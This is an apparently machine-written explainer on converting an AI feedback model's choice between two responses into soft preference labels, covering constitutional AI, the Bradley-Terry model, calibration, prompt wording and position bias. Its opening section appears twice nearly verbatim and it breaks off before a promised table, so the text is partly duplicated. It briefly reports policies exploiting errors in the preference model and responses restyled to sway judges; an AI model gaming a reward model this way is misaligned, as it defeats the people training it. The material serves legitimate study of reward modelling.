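# Turning an AI Judge's Choice Between Two Responses into a Soft Preference Label

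## From two responses to a reward: the steps and the terms

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second language model's judgments of which of two responses is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters make these judgments. Both methods use the judgments to train a separate model that scores responses, and the score serves as the reward that the language model is trained to increase.

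Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. More data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias, which the scoring model learns.

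Unlike a rater's click, a language model's choice also comes with a probability. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, so when it is asked "which is better, A or B?", it assigns a probability to each answer, say 0.7 for A. A developer can record only that A won, or keep the probability and train on 0.7. This decision affects how large a reward the trained model later receives for writing something like A.

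### The pipeline in constitutional AI

The best-documented early case is constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a helpful and harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Human guidance on harm came only from a short list of written principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples.

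The method needs a reasonable starting model before it can compare responses. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises its answers according to a principle, and rewrites them. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text, on these rewrites and some ordinary helpful answers. This produced the first version of the *policy*, the model that reinforcement learning then trains.

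1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt. The harmlessness prompts numbered 182,831: people trying to bait a model into bad behaviour wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the other 140,335.
2. A separate language model, the *feedback model*, receives the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one *principle* drawn at random from a set of 16. One of the principles asks which response is less harmful, and which one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
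3. The feedback model's answer becomes a label for that pair. Each prompt yields one comparison, so there are 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons.
4. Bai and colleagues mixed these with 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness that human raters had labelled, and fitted a *preference model* to the whole set. The preference model reads one response at a time and gives it a single score.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores.

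The feedback model is not used in the last step, reinforcement learning. Its judgments affect the policy only through the preference model, which must score responses to many unlabelled prompts because the reinforcement learning runs added 965,442 model-generated prompts to those already in use.

The two halves of the data also have different kinds of labels. Anthropic had collected its helpfulness comparisons for an earlier project, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how it did so.

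## From two responses to a reward: the steps and the terms

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second language model's judgments of which of two responses is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters make these judgments. Both methods use the judgments to train a separate model that scores responses, and the score serves as the reward for training the language model.

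Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more data averages out the noise but not the bias, which the scoring model learns.

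A language model's choice also comes with a probability, which a rater's click lacks. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, so when asked "which is better, A or B?", it might assign 0.7 to A. A developer can record only that A won, or train on the 0.7. The decision affects how large a reward the trained model later receives for writing something like A.

### The pipeline in constitutional AI

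The running example is constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a helpful and harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Human guidance on harm came only from a short list of written principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples.

The method needs a reasonable starting model before it compares any responses. To make one, Bai and colleagues had a model trained only to be helpful answer prompts that invite harmful replies, criticise its own answers using a principle, and rewrite them. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text, on these rewrites and some ordinary helpful answers. The result is the first version of the *policy*, the model that reinforcement learning later changes. The next steps are as follows.

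1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt. The harmlessness prompts numbered 182,831: people trying to bait a model into bad behaviour wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the other 140,335.
2. A separate language model, the *feedback model*, receives the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one *principle* drawn at random from a set of 16. One of the principles asks which response is less harmful, and tells the model to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say.
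3. The feedback model's answer becomes a label for that pair. Each prompt yields one comparison, which makes 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons.
4. Bai and colleagues mixed these with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons that human raters had labelled, and fitted a *preference model* to the whole set. The preference model reads one response at a time, along with its prompt, and gives it a single score.
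5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores.

The feedback model is not used in the last step. Its judgments affect the policy only through the preference model, which has to score responses to many prompts that never appeared in a comparison, because the reinforcement learning runs added 965,442 model-generated prompts to those already in use.

The two halves of the data also carry different kinds of label. The helpfulness comparisons follow the procedure described in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as wins of equal weight. So the preference model in constitutional AI was trained on hard labels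 for helpfulness and, in the basic version, on probabilities for harmlessness, and it combined both in one score. The confidence of the harmlessness labels may therefore also affect how much weight harmlessness has in that score relative to helpfulness.

### Token probabilities, labels and written reasoning

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, so software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, instead. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6, so values closer to zero mean more likely tokens.

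Constitutional AI takes the feedback model's log-probabilities for the two options, (A) and (B), and rescales the corresponding probabilities to sum to one. The result is a *soft label*, a probability between 0 and 1 that one response is better. A *hard label* is exactly 0 or 1 and records only the winner. Rounding to hard labels makes a 51-to-49 split look the same as a 99-to-1 split.

Bai and colleagues also ran a version with *chain-of-thought*, reasoning that a model writes out before it gives its verdict. For this version, they used a feedback model already trained by RLHF to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained one. The reasoning typically ended by naming an option, which left the probability of that option close to 1, so the researchers clamped such labels to between 40 and 60 percent. Chain-of-thought was only a variant in 2022, but Lambert notes that letting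 the judging model explain itself and then select an answer is now more common than comparing the probabilities of two tokens. The overconfidence that Bai and colleagues found is therefore relevant to what is now ordinary practice.

### From labels to scores

Labels describe pairs, and a reward has to describe a single response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests. It gives each item a positive strength $p$, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the total:

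$$P(A > B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item of strength 4 thus beats an item of strength 1 four times in five. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores enters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

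That difference is the *reward margin*. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 means 73 percent, and a margin of 2 means 88 percent. Conversely, a probability $p$ corresponds to a margin of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The margin is 0.41 for a probability of 0.6, 1.39 for 0.8, and 4.60 for 0.99. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 adds only 0.19 to the probability but more than triples the margin. One unit of margin equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so those last two margins are roughly 240 and 800 Elo points.

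The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because it gives each response a single score, and single scores always produce a consistent ranking. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

In the last step, the score becomes the reward, minus a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose settings constitutional AI reused, says there is "no good reason" for using the raw score. The researchers used it because earlier work had, and they suspected that penalizing bad responses more heavily would work better. They also checked whether the scores were reliable as probabilities. For a preference model trained only on helpfulness data, the share of pairs it ranked correctly at each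 score margin closely followed the logistic curve. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, the margins were slightly too small.

That agreement weakened at high scores. In another experiment, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained policies against one of the models. Early in training, both models gave the policies similar scores. Later, the model that wasn't used to train the policies gave them lower scores than the other did, a sign that the policies were exploiting errors in the model used for training.

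### Calibration and accuracy

A labeler (human or machine) is *accurate* if it often picks the better response. It is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, under which a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ should be correct, for every $p$.

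Suppose two labelers judge the same 100 pairs and each picks the better response in 80 of them. One assigns a probability of 0.8 to every choice, and the other assigns 0.99. Hard labels discard this difference in confidence, but soft labels keep it. The first labeler is perfectly calibrated, and its labels correspond to a margin of 1.39. The second makes 20 errors when its probability implies only one, and its labels correspond to a margin of 4.60 on every pair, including the 20 it got wrong.

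In real systems, too, a more accurate model can have less reliable confidence. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a much deeper modern one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

Two numbers commonly summarise how good a set of probabilities is. *Expected calibration error* sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

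$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable.

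The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The table shows both measures for the two labelers and three others, assuming that response A is better in half of the pairs.

| Labeler | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every verdict | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
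| 0.99 on every verdict | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| 1 on every verdict (hard labels) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 on the easy half (95% right), 0.65 on the hard half (65% right) | 80% | 0 | 0.138 |
| 0.5 for A on every pair | 50% (a coin toss) | 0 | 0.250 |

The labeler that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a source of training labels. It ignores the responses and gives only the *base rate*, the overall frequency with which A is better, which here is one half. Its labels set a target margin of zero for every pair, and a preference model that matched them would give the policy no reward differences to learn from.

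The Brier score detects this because it measures more than calibration. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits the score into the variance of the outcome, minus the *sharpness* (how much of that variance the predictions account for), plus the miscalibration. For the constant 0.5 the sum is 0.25 − 0 + 0. For the labeler at 0.99 it is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.036, and for the labeler at 0.8 it is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0. The labeler that tells easy pairs from hard ones, a distinction that soft labels can record but hard labels can't, has a sharpness of 0.1125, so it scores better than the flat 0.8 with no better accuracy or calibration.

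On a finite sample, the useless labeler can even have a lower calibration error than an honest one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that always stating the base rate gives a lower error than honest probabilities under every calibration measure known until then. For example, if an honest prediction of 0.6 is alone in its bin, it misses the outcome by 0.4 or 0.6, while a constant prediction of 0.5 puts all the outcomes into one bin, where they average out. There is also a trade-off between sharpness and calibration, because more informative predictions are harder to calibrate, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes. Any procedure that moves labels towards 0.5, such as clamping, therefore needs checking for both sharpness and calibration.

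All of these measures depend on a correct answer about which response is better, and for preferences that answer is somebody's judgement. In the earlier Anthropic project, the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons, so a feedback model calibrated against one group could easily be overconfident against the other.

A feedback model's verdict goes through several conversions before it becomes a reward. The prompt turns a principle into a question, token probabilities become a label, the preference model compresses labels into scores, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce the highest-scoring responses. Each conversion can erase or exaggerate the difference between a close call and a clear one. How much does each conversion change this difference, and how much can a developer repair by adjusting the label when the probabilities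 are already distorted?

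## How the question is put to the feedback model

### The multiple-choice prompt

In constitutional AI, the feedback model reads one block of text and predicts how it continues. Bai and colleagues laid this text out as a multiple-choice question, with these parts in order:

1. The line "Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant", and then the conversation. Whether a reply is harmful often depends on the request, so the feedback model needs both.
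2. The principle, written as an instruction, for example "Choose the less harmful response."
3. The word "Options:", and below it the two responses, each after its letter, (A) or (B).
4. The words "The answer is:", where the text stops.

The prompt ends with "The answer is:", which makes (A) and (B) the obvious continuations, so a developer can read their probabilities as the model's verdict. If the prompt stopped after response (B), the model could plausibly continue with a third option, a comment or the person's next message, and the letters would get little of the probability.

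Having the model answer with a letter also keeps response length out of the comparison. A developer could instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each response, but longer responses usually get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Those probabilities would also measure how typical a response is rather than how good it is. The order of the options still affects the model's choice, so many developers ask twice, with the responses swapped the second time.

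Bai and colleagues put several worked examples before the question, a technique called *few-shot prompting*. Each example is laid out like the real question, with a prewritten conversation, two prewritten responses and its own randomly drawn principle. In the examples they published for the variant with written reasoning, the answer stays the same whichever principle is drawn. One example compares two outlines for an essay on the fall of Rome, and its answer is the outline with numbered sections, even if the principle is about racism and sexism. Such examples teach the model the format and a general sense of "better", but they may also teach it to pay less attention to the exact principle.

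The examples help explain why a pretrained model could do this job without any training to follow instructions. Such a model only continues text, but here the text is a series of questions, each followed by the correct letter, so the most likely continuation is another correct letter. To predict it, the model has to use what it learned in pretraining about what people consider harmful.

Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two responses, using 438 pairs with known answers. Models were right on well over 90 percent of the 221 older pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. The trend across model sizes led them to expect that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

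### One principle per label

The 16 principles overlap a lot, but they don't all favour the same response. One is to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". Another is to choose the less harmful response while avoiding any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Three of the 16 include a warning like this. Bai and colleagues tried such wording because policies trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurances to most of their replies to hostile prompts. They thought the wording helped, judging by the responses they read.

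They also report that drawing a principle at random for each comparison made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle throughout. They give no numbers for this and don't define "robust". They did measure the effect of the number of principles at the earlier stage, where a model rewrites its own answers, and found that it didn't significantly change how harmless the rewrites were.

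Random drawing changes the meaning of a soft label. Each label is the probability that response A is better *according to one principle*, but the preference model never sees which principle that was. It has one score per response, so the best it can do is match the average label. If $q_k$ is the feedback model's probability for A under principle $k$, the target is

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} q_k$$

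Because each pair gets only one draw, the averaging happens across similar pairs.

Suppose someone wants help reading a partner's private messages. Response A refuses and explains at length why this is wrong. Response B declines in one sentence and suggests talking to the partner. The feedback model gives A a probability of 0.9 when the principle is about being as harmless and ethical as possible, and 0.3 when it is about preachiness.

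| Principles used | Average soft label for A | Target margin | Average hard label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Preachiness only | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Both, equally often | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 13 like the first, 3 like the second | 0.79 | 1.31 | 0.81 |

The last row has the same proportions as the real list. It shows that the mix of principles in the list determines their weights, so adding a near-copy of an existing principle moves every average towards that principle, even if no one intended it.

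Averaging also turns hard labels into soft ones, because the mean of the ones and zeros is the share of principles that favour A. But it loses information, because an average of 0.6 can mean either that the principles disagree sharply or that the pair is a close call under all of them. Even if the feedback model is perfectly calibrated for every principle, the resulting preference model is therefore calibrated to predict how likely A is to win under a randomly drawn principle, not under any particular one.

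Reward margins therefore shrink where principles conflict and stay large where they agree. The policy then gains most from changes that nearly all the principles favour, and less from exploiting the wording of one. This may explain the robustness that Bai and colleagues noticed, though they didn't test this explanation.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a follow-up by Anthropic, replaced the list of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that the largest dialogue models could generalize from it to harmless behaviour. With a single principle there is no averaging across principles, and each label depends on how the feedback model interprets a very broad phrase.

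### Instructions and examples in Google's RLAIF study

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google measured how much the parts of the prompt contribute. Their feedback models were versions of PaLM 2, a 2023 family of Google language models, that could follow instructions but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The study covered summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Its main result was that human evaluators liked policies trained on AI labels as much as policies trained on human labels for the first two tasks, and rated them harmless more often (88 versus 76 percent) for the third.

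To compare prompts, Lee and colleagues took 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that already had a human choice. Each prompt contained a preamble with instructions, optional worked examples, the pair, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". They averaged the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" over both orders of the responses to get a soft label, then rounded it to a winner and counted how often that winner matched the human choice.

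The short preamble for summarization tells the model that it is an expert rater and should output the number of the better summary. The detailed preamble first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions for human raters. The table shows the percentage of matches for the largest PaLM 2 model when it doesn't write out its reasoning.

| Preamble | Worked examples | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
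|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short | 1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Short | 2 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8 | – | – |

With about 3,500 pairs, each of these percentages has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, so many of the differences are too small to interpret. The detailed preamble may help a little with summarization. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarization benefits more from detailed instructions because it is the more complex task.

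The fall from 77.4 to 69.8 percent with eight examples is far too large to be chance. Lee and colleagues had checked that all the prompts fitted into the model's input. To see whether they had picked bad examples, they ran the short preamble ten times, each with one randomly chosen example. The best trial reached 76.1 percent, the same as with no example. They suspect that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it. But the trials used only one example each, so they don't explain why eight caused such a large drop.

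Examples helped only with harmlessness. The instruction for that task is to choose the *most harmful* response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". The two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware, show that the more harmful response is the right answer. This may be why they helped, although Lee and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

These percentages don't measure calibration, because Lee and colleagues rounded the labels before counting. For summarization, they also kept only pairs on which the human rater was very confident, so those figures come from easy comparisons and exclude the close ones, for which a label near 0.5 would have been correct.

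It is also unclear how much a better prompt improves the final policy. Lee and colleagues trained one summarization policy on labels from the short preamble and another on labels from the detailed preamble plus written reasoning. The second set of labels matched human choices 78.0 percent of the time. People preferred the second policy's summaries in 59 percent of comparisons, or 55 percent after a correction for length. Yet the second policy's preference model agreed with new human choices only 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for the first policy's. With only two policies, it's hard to know what caused the improvement.

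Changing the feedback model affected agreement with humans more than changing the instructions did. With the detailed preamble and written reasoning, the largest PaLM 2 model matched human choices in 78.0 percent of summarization pairs, a smaller one in 73.8 percent and the smallest in 62.7 percent.

Changing what the model has to decide can matter more than rewording the question. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare answers to various kinds of prompt. When asked a general question about quality, the model agreed with human checkers on 56 percent of mathematics pairs and 48 percent of multiple-choice pairs, which is close to chance. It tended to reward detail and style. When it first checked each final answer against a reference solution and then compared the reasoning of the correct ones, agreement rose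 to 80 and 82 percent. No rewording in Google's study raised agreement by nearly as much, but the method needs questions with known answers, and questions about harmlessness rarely have them.

### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

Bai et al. and Lee et al. show the model both responses in the same prompt. The alternative is to show it one response at a time and ask for a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. A developer can then compare two scores to get a label, or use the score directly as a reward.

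According to a summary in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), a judge that compares two responses has a reference point and agrees better with human raters than one that scores each response separately, but verbosity and tone sway it more easily. A judge that scores responses separately is easier to fool with responses written to trick it.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how much style affects a judge's preference. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and asked again. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the rewritten response won about 35 percent of direct comparisons, but only 9 percent when the judge scored each response separately. If a feedback model behaves like this, the preference model learns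 to reward the style, and the policy learns to produce it.

However, this stability of separate scores comes partly from their coarseness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different score values. On 7,000 pairs, separate scoring ended in a tie 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for direct comparison. Direct comparison also raised the effective rate of choosing the better response from 60.5 to 80.6 percent.

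The two results are consistent. A tie between coarse scores is correct when the responses differ only in style, but it loses information when one response is better. Comparing the responses directly produces more training signal per pair, but some of that signal reflects style.

Judges rarely choose a tie when it is offered as a third option. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, told the judges to consider only formatting, and let them answer "C" for a tie. The four judges chose the tie in 2.4 to 7.3 percent of cases. When they scored the same responses separately, they gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases.

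A tie option also means the developer must decide how to handle the tie's probability. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.09, B 0.01 and a tie 0.90. If the developer drops the tie and rescales the rest, the label for A is 0.9, with a margin of 2.20. If the developer splits the tie's probability equally between A and B, the label is 0.54, with a margin of 0.16. The prompt in constitutional AI avoids this choice by offering only (A) and (B). A soft label can still express a tie as 0.5 if the model divides its probability evenly between them.

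### How far rewording moves a verdict

Developers write these prompts by hand, and another wording of the same question might have given different labels. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models with two prompts meant to be equivalent, asking each question 20 times per prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases.

That figure probably overstates the effect of wording. The second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, and the response pairs were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges were also inconsistent when the prompt stayed the same. In the main experiment, an average of 13.6 percent of repeated verdicts differed from the majority, so some majorities could have changed by chance.

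Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated wording from chance. They gave 25 judges from eight developers each item in two wordings and repeated the identical prompts as a baseline. The cost of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement between the two wordings. It varied a lot with the kind of answer required:

| Task | Answer format | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
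|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage better answers a query | A or B | 3.4 |
| Is a statement correct | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| How coherent is a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt was identical, but only 79.2 percent when the wording changed. Much of this drop comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss of consistency fell to 7.4 points. This favours asking the judge to choose between two responses rather than rate them, if the labels shouldn't depend on phrasing.

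The 4.5-point loss for choosing the better response is uncertain. Models from the same developer tend to share sensitivities, and after allowing for this, the researchers couldn't establish that the loss exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance. They also used only pairs on which a clear majority of human raters agreed. Together with Yagubyan's result, this suggests that wording matters little for clear cases and much more for close ones.

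Both studies counted changed verdicts, which is the right measure for hard labels but a poor one for soft labels. If a new wording moves the probability for A from 0.52 to 0.48, the hard label flips from 1 to 0, but the target margin changes by only 0.16. If it moves the probability from 0.60 to 0.95, the verdict stays the same but the margin rises from 0.41 to 2.94. A new wording can therefore leave the verdicts unchanged and still make the reward much stronger or weaker.

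## Reading a probability from the answer

### From two log-probabilities to a label

When the prompt ends with "The answer is:", the feedback model assigns a log-probability to every possible next token. The developer needs only those for A and B. Suppose they are −0.9 and −1.6.

1. Exponentiating turns them back into probabilities: $e^{-0.9} = 0.41$ and $e^{-1.6} = 0.20$.
2. These add up to 0.61. The other 0.39 belongs to tokens that name neither option, and the developer discards it.
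3. Dividing each probability by the sum gives the soft label, 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

Writing $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the two log-probabilities, the whole calculation is

$$q_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the target margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities, here 0.7. A bias that adds 0.5 to the log-probability of A, regardless of the responses' content, therefore raises the target margin by 0.5.

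### When the discarded probability matters

Using 0.67 as the label assumes that the discarded 39 percent of the probability would have split between A and B in the same two-to-one ratio. The probability of A would be 0.41 if all of it would have led to a verdict for B, and 0.80 if all of it would have led to a verdict for A. The target margin could therefore be anywhere from −0.38 to 1.37. The label does not show how much probability was discarded, because log-probabilities of −5.9 and −6.6 also produce 0.67, with 99.6 percent discarded.

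How much this matters depends on what the model would have written instead. Some of the discarded probability may belong to the same answers in another form, such as a lower-case letter or "Response A", and the assumption is reasonable for that part. It is less safe when the model was about to refuse or start working through the problem.

A chat model's likeliest option letter at the first token can differ from the option it chooses in its written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models on multiple-choice questions. On a set of exam questions, they differed 51.4 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 13.2 percent for the largest, and 9 to 15 percent for three Mistral models. Many replies opened with a phrase like "Sure", and others were refusals. The smallest Llama model refused every question in one group about moral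 scenarios, which suggests that chat models may also refuse to compare harmful responses. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't remove it.

The feedback model in basic constitutional AI probably had this problem less, because it was a pretrained model with no tendency to greet or refuse, and the worked examples in its prompt all ended in a letter.

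In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked judges to compare two responses and answer with exactly one character. They then checked whether the most likely first token was one of the two verdict tokens. It almost always was for Llama and Phi models, but for three small Qwen3 models on difficult technical questions, it was some other token on 12 to 49 percent of pairs. The result also depended on the symbols used. For one Qwen3 model, the most likely first token was a verdict on 51 percent of pairs when the options were X and Y, and on 68 percent when they were 1 and 2.

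When a model didn't begin its answer with a verdict, the verdict from comparing the two option tokens depended mostly on which response came first. Villuri and colleagues swapped the responses and asked again. The option tokens favored the same position both times on 89.7 percent of these pairs, nearly always the first, compared with 47.5 percent for the verdict at the end of a written answer. Accuracy barely fell, because the models were close to guessing on these pairs with either method. A soft label for such a pair should be near 0.5, but a single reading can be close to 0 or 1, depending on the order of the responses.

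A developer can detect these pairs by recording the sum of the two option probabilities, which requires no extra model calls. Villuri and colleagues had the model write out an answer only when its first token wasn't a verdict, and this avoided 85.5 percent of the writing. But even when a model opened with a verdict, the rest of its answer supported the other response in up to 5.5 percent of cases.

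### Three meanings of "0.67 for A"

A label of 0.67 measures how likely the model is to write the letter A rather than B, which is not the same as the model's confidence that A is better or the share of people who would prefer A.

The letter can become more likely for reasons unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues showed their models a format example that ended in "Answer: C". The largest Llama 2 model then gave C the highest first-token probability on about 85 percent of opinion questions, compared with 32 percent when the instruction had no example. Its written answers were spread much more evenly, so most of the increase came from copying the example.

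A judge's confidence that a response is better can also differ from the share of readers who prefer it. Suppose two summaries are identical except that B has a small spelling mistake. A judge could be 95 percent sure that A is better, while only 55 percent of readers pick A because most don't notice the mistake. Used as labels, these numbers give target margins of 2.94 and 0.20.

The Bradley-Terry model describes how often A wins a contest, so if the reward is meant to reflect people's preferences, the natural target is the share of people who prefer A. Training on the judge's confidence instead would give a large reward for avoiding a spelling mistake that few readers notice. The prompt "Which is better?" doesn't specify either quantity, and the probability of the judge's answer letter equals one of them only if the model happens to be calibrated for it.

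### Position bias

Here the responses are called X and Y to distinguish them from the option letters. A judge without position bias gives X the same probability of winning whether X is listed first or second. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, write this condition as $P(X,Y) = 1 - P(Y,X)$, where $P$ is the probability that the response listed first wins.

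Lee and colleagues tested their PaLM 2 feedback models by showing them each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often each model chose the same position both times.

| Model | Same position chosen in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second, 91% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second, 99% |

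Some contradictions would occur even without position bias. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice in half of the pairs, but it would favour the first and second positions equally often. The lopsided last column shows that these models did have a position bias.

Position bias varies widely among newer models. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges in spring 2026. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50 percent. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

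Position bias also depends on the task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points in that study, which used chatbot answers. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model favoured the second position in 794 of those pairs and the first in one.

By autumn 2026, the order of the responses had almost no effect on some judges' verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change by chance, then swapped the order of the responses. Beyond the changes expected by chance, the swap changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, but at most 6 for five models from 2026. All these judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the result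 may not apply to probabilities read directly after the prompt.

### Averaging both orders

The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the responses swapped, and average the two probabilities for the same response. Suppose response X comes first, labeled A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. With the order reversed, X is labeled B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.3. The label for X is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Averaging the probabilities for the letter A, 0.9 and 0.7, would be a mistake because A refers to a different response each time.

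Lee and colleagues averaged in this way for all their labels. Saito and colleagues, who used verdicts instead of probabilities, counted a pair as a draw when the two orders gave different verdicts. Bai and colleagues don't mention a second query when describing their labelling method.

Averaging removes the advantage a response gets from its position, but it can make a biased judge look undecided. The table compares the plain average with the average of the two margins (log-odds), converted back into a probability.

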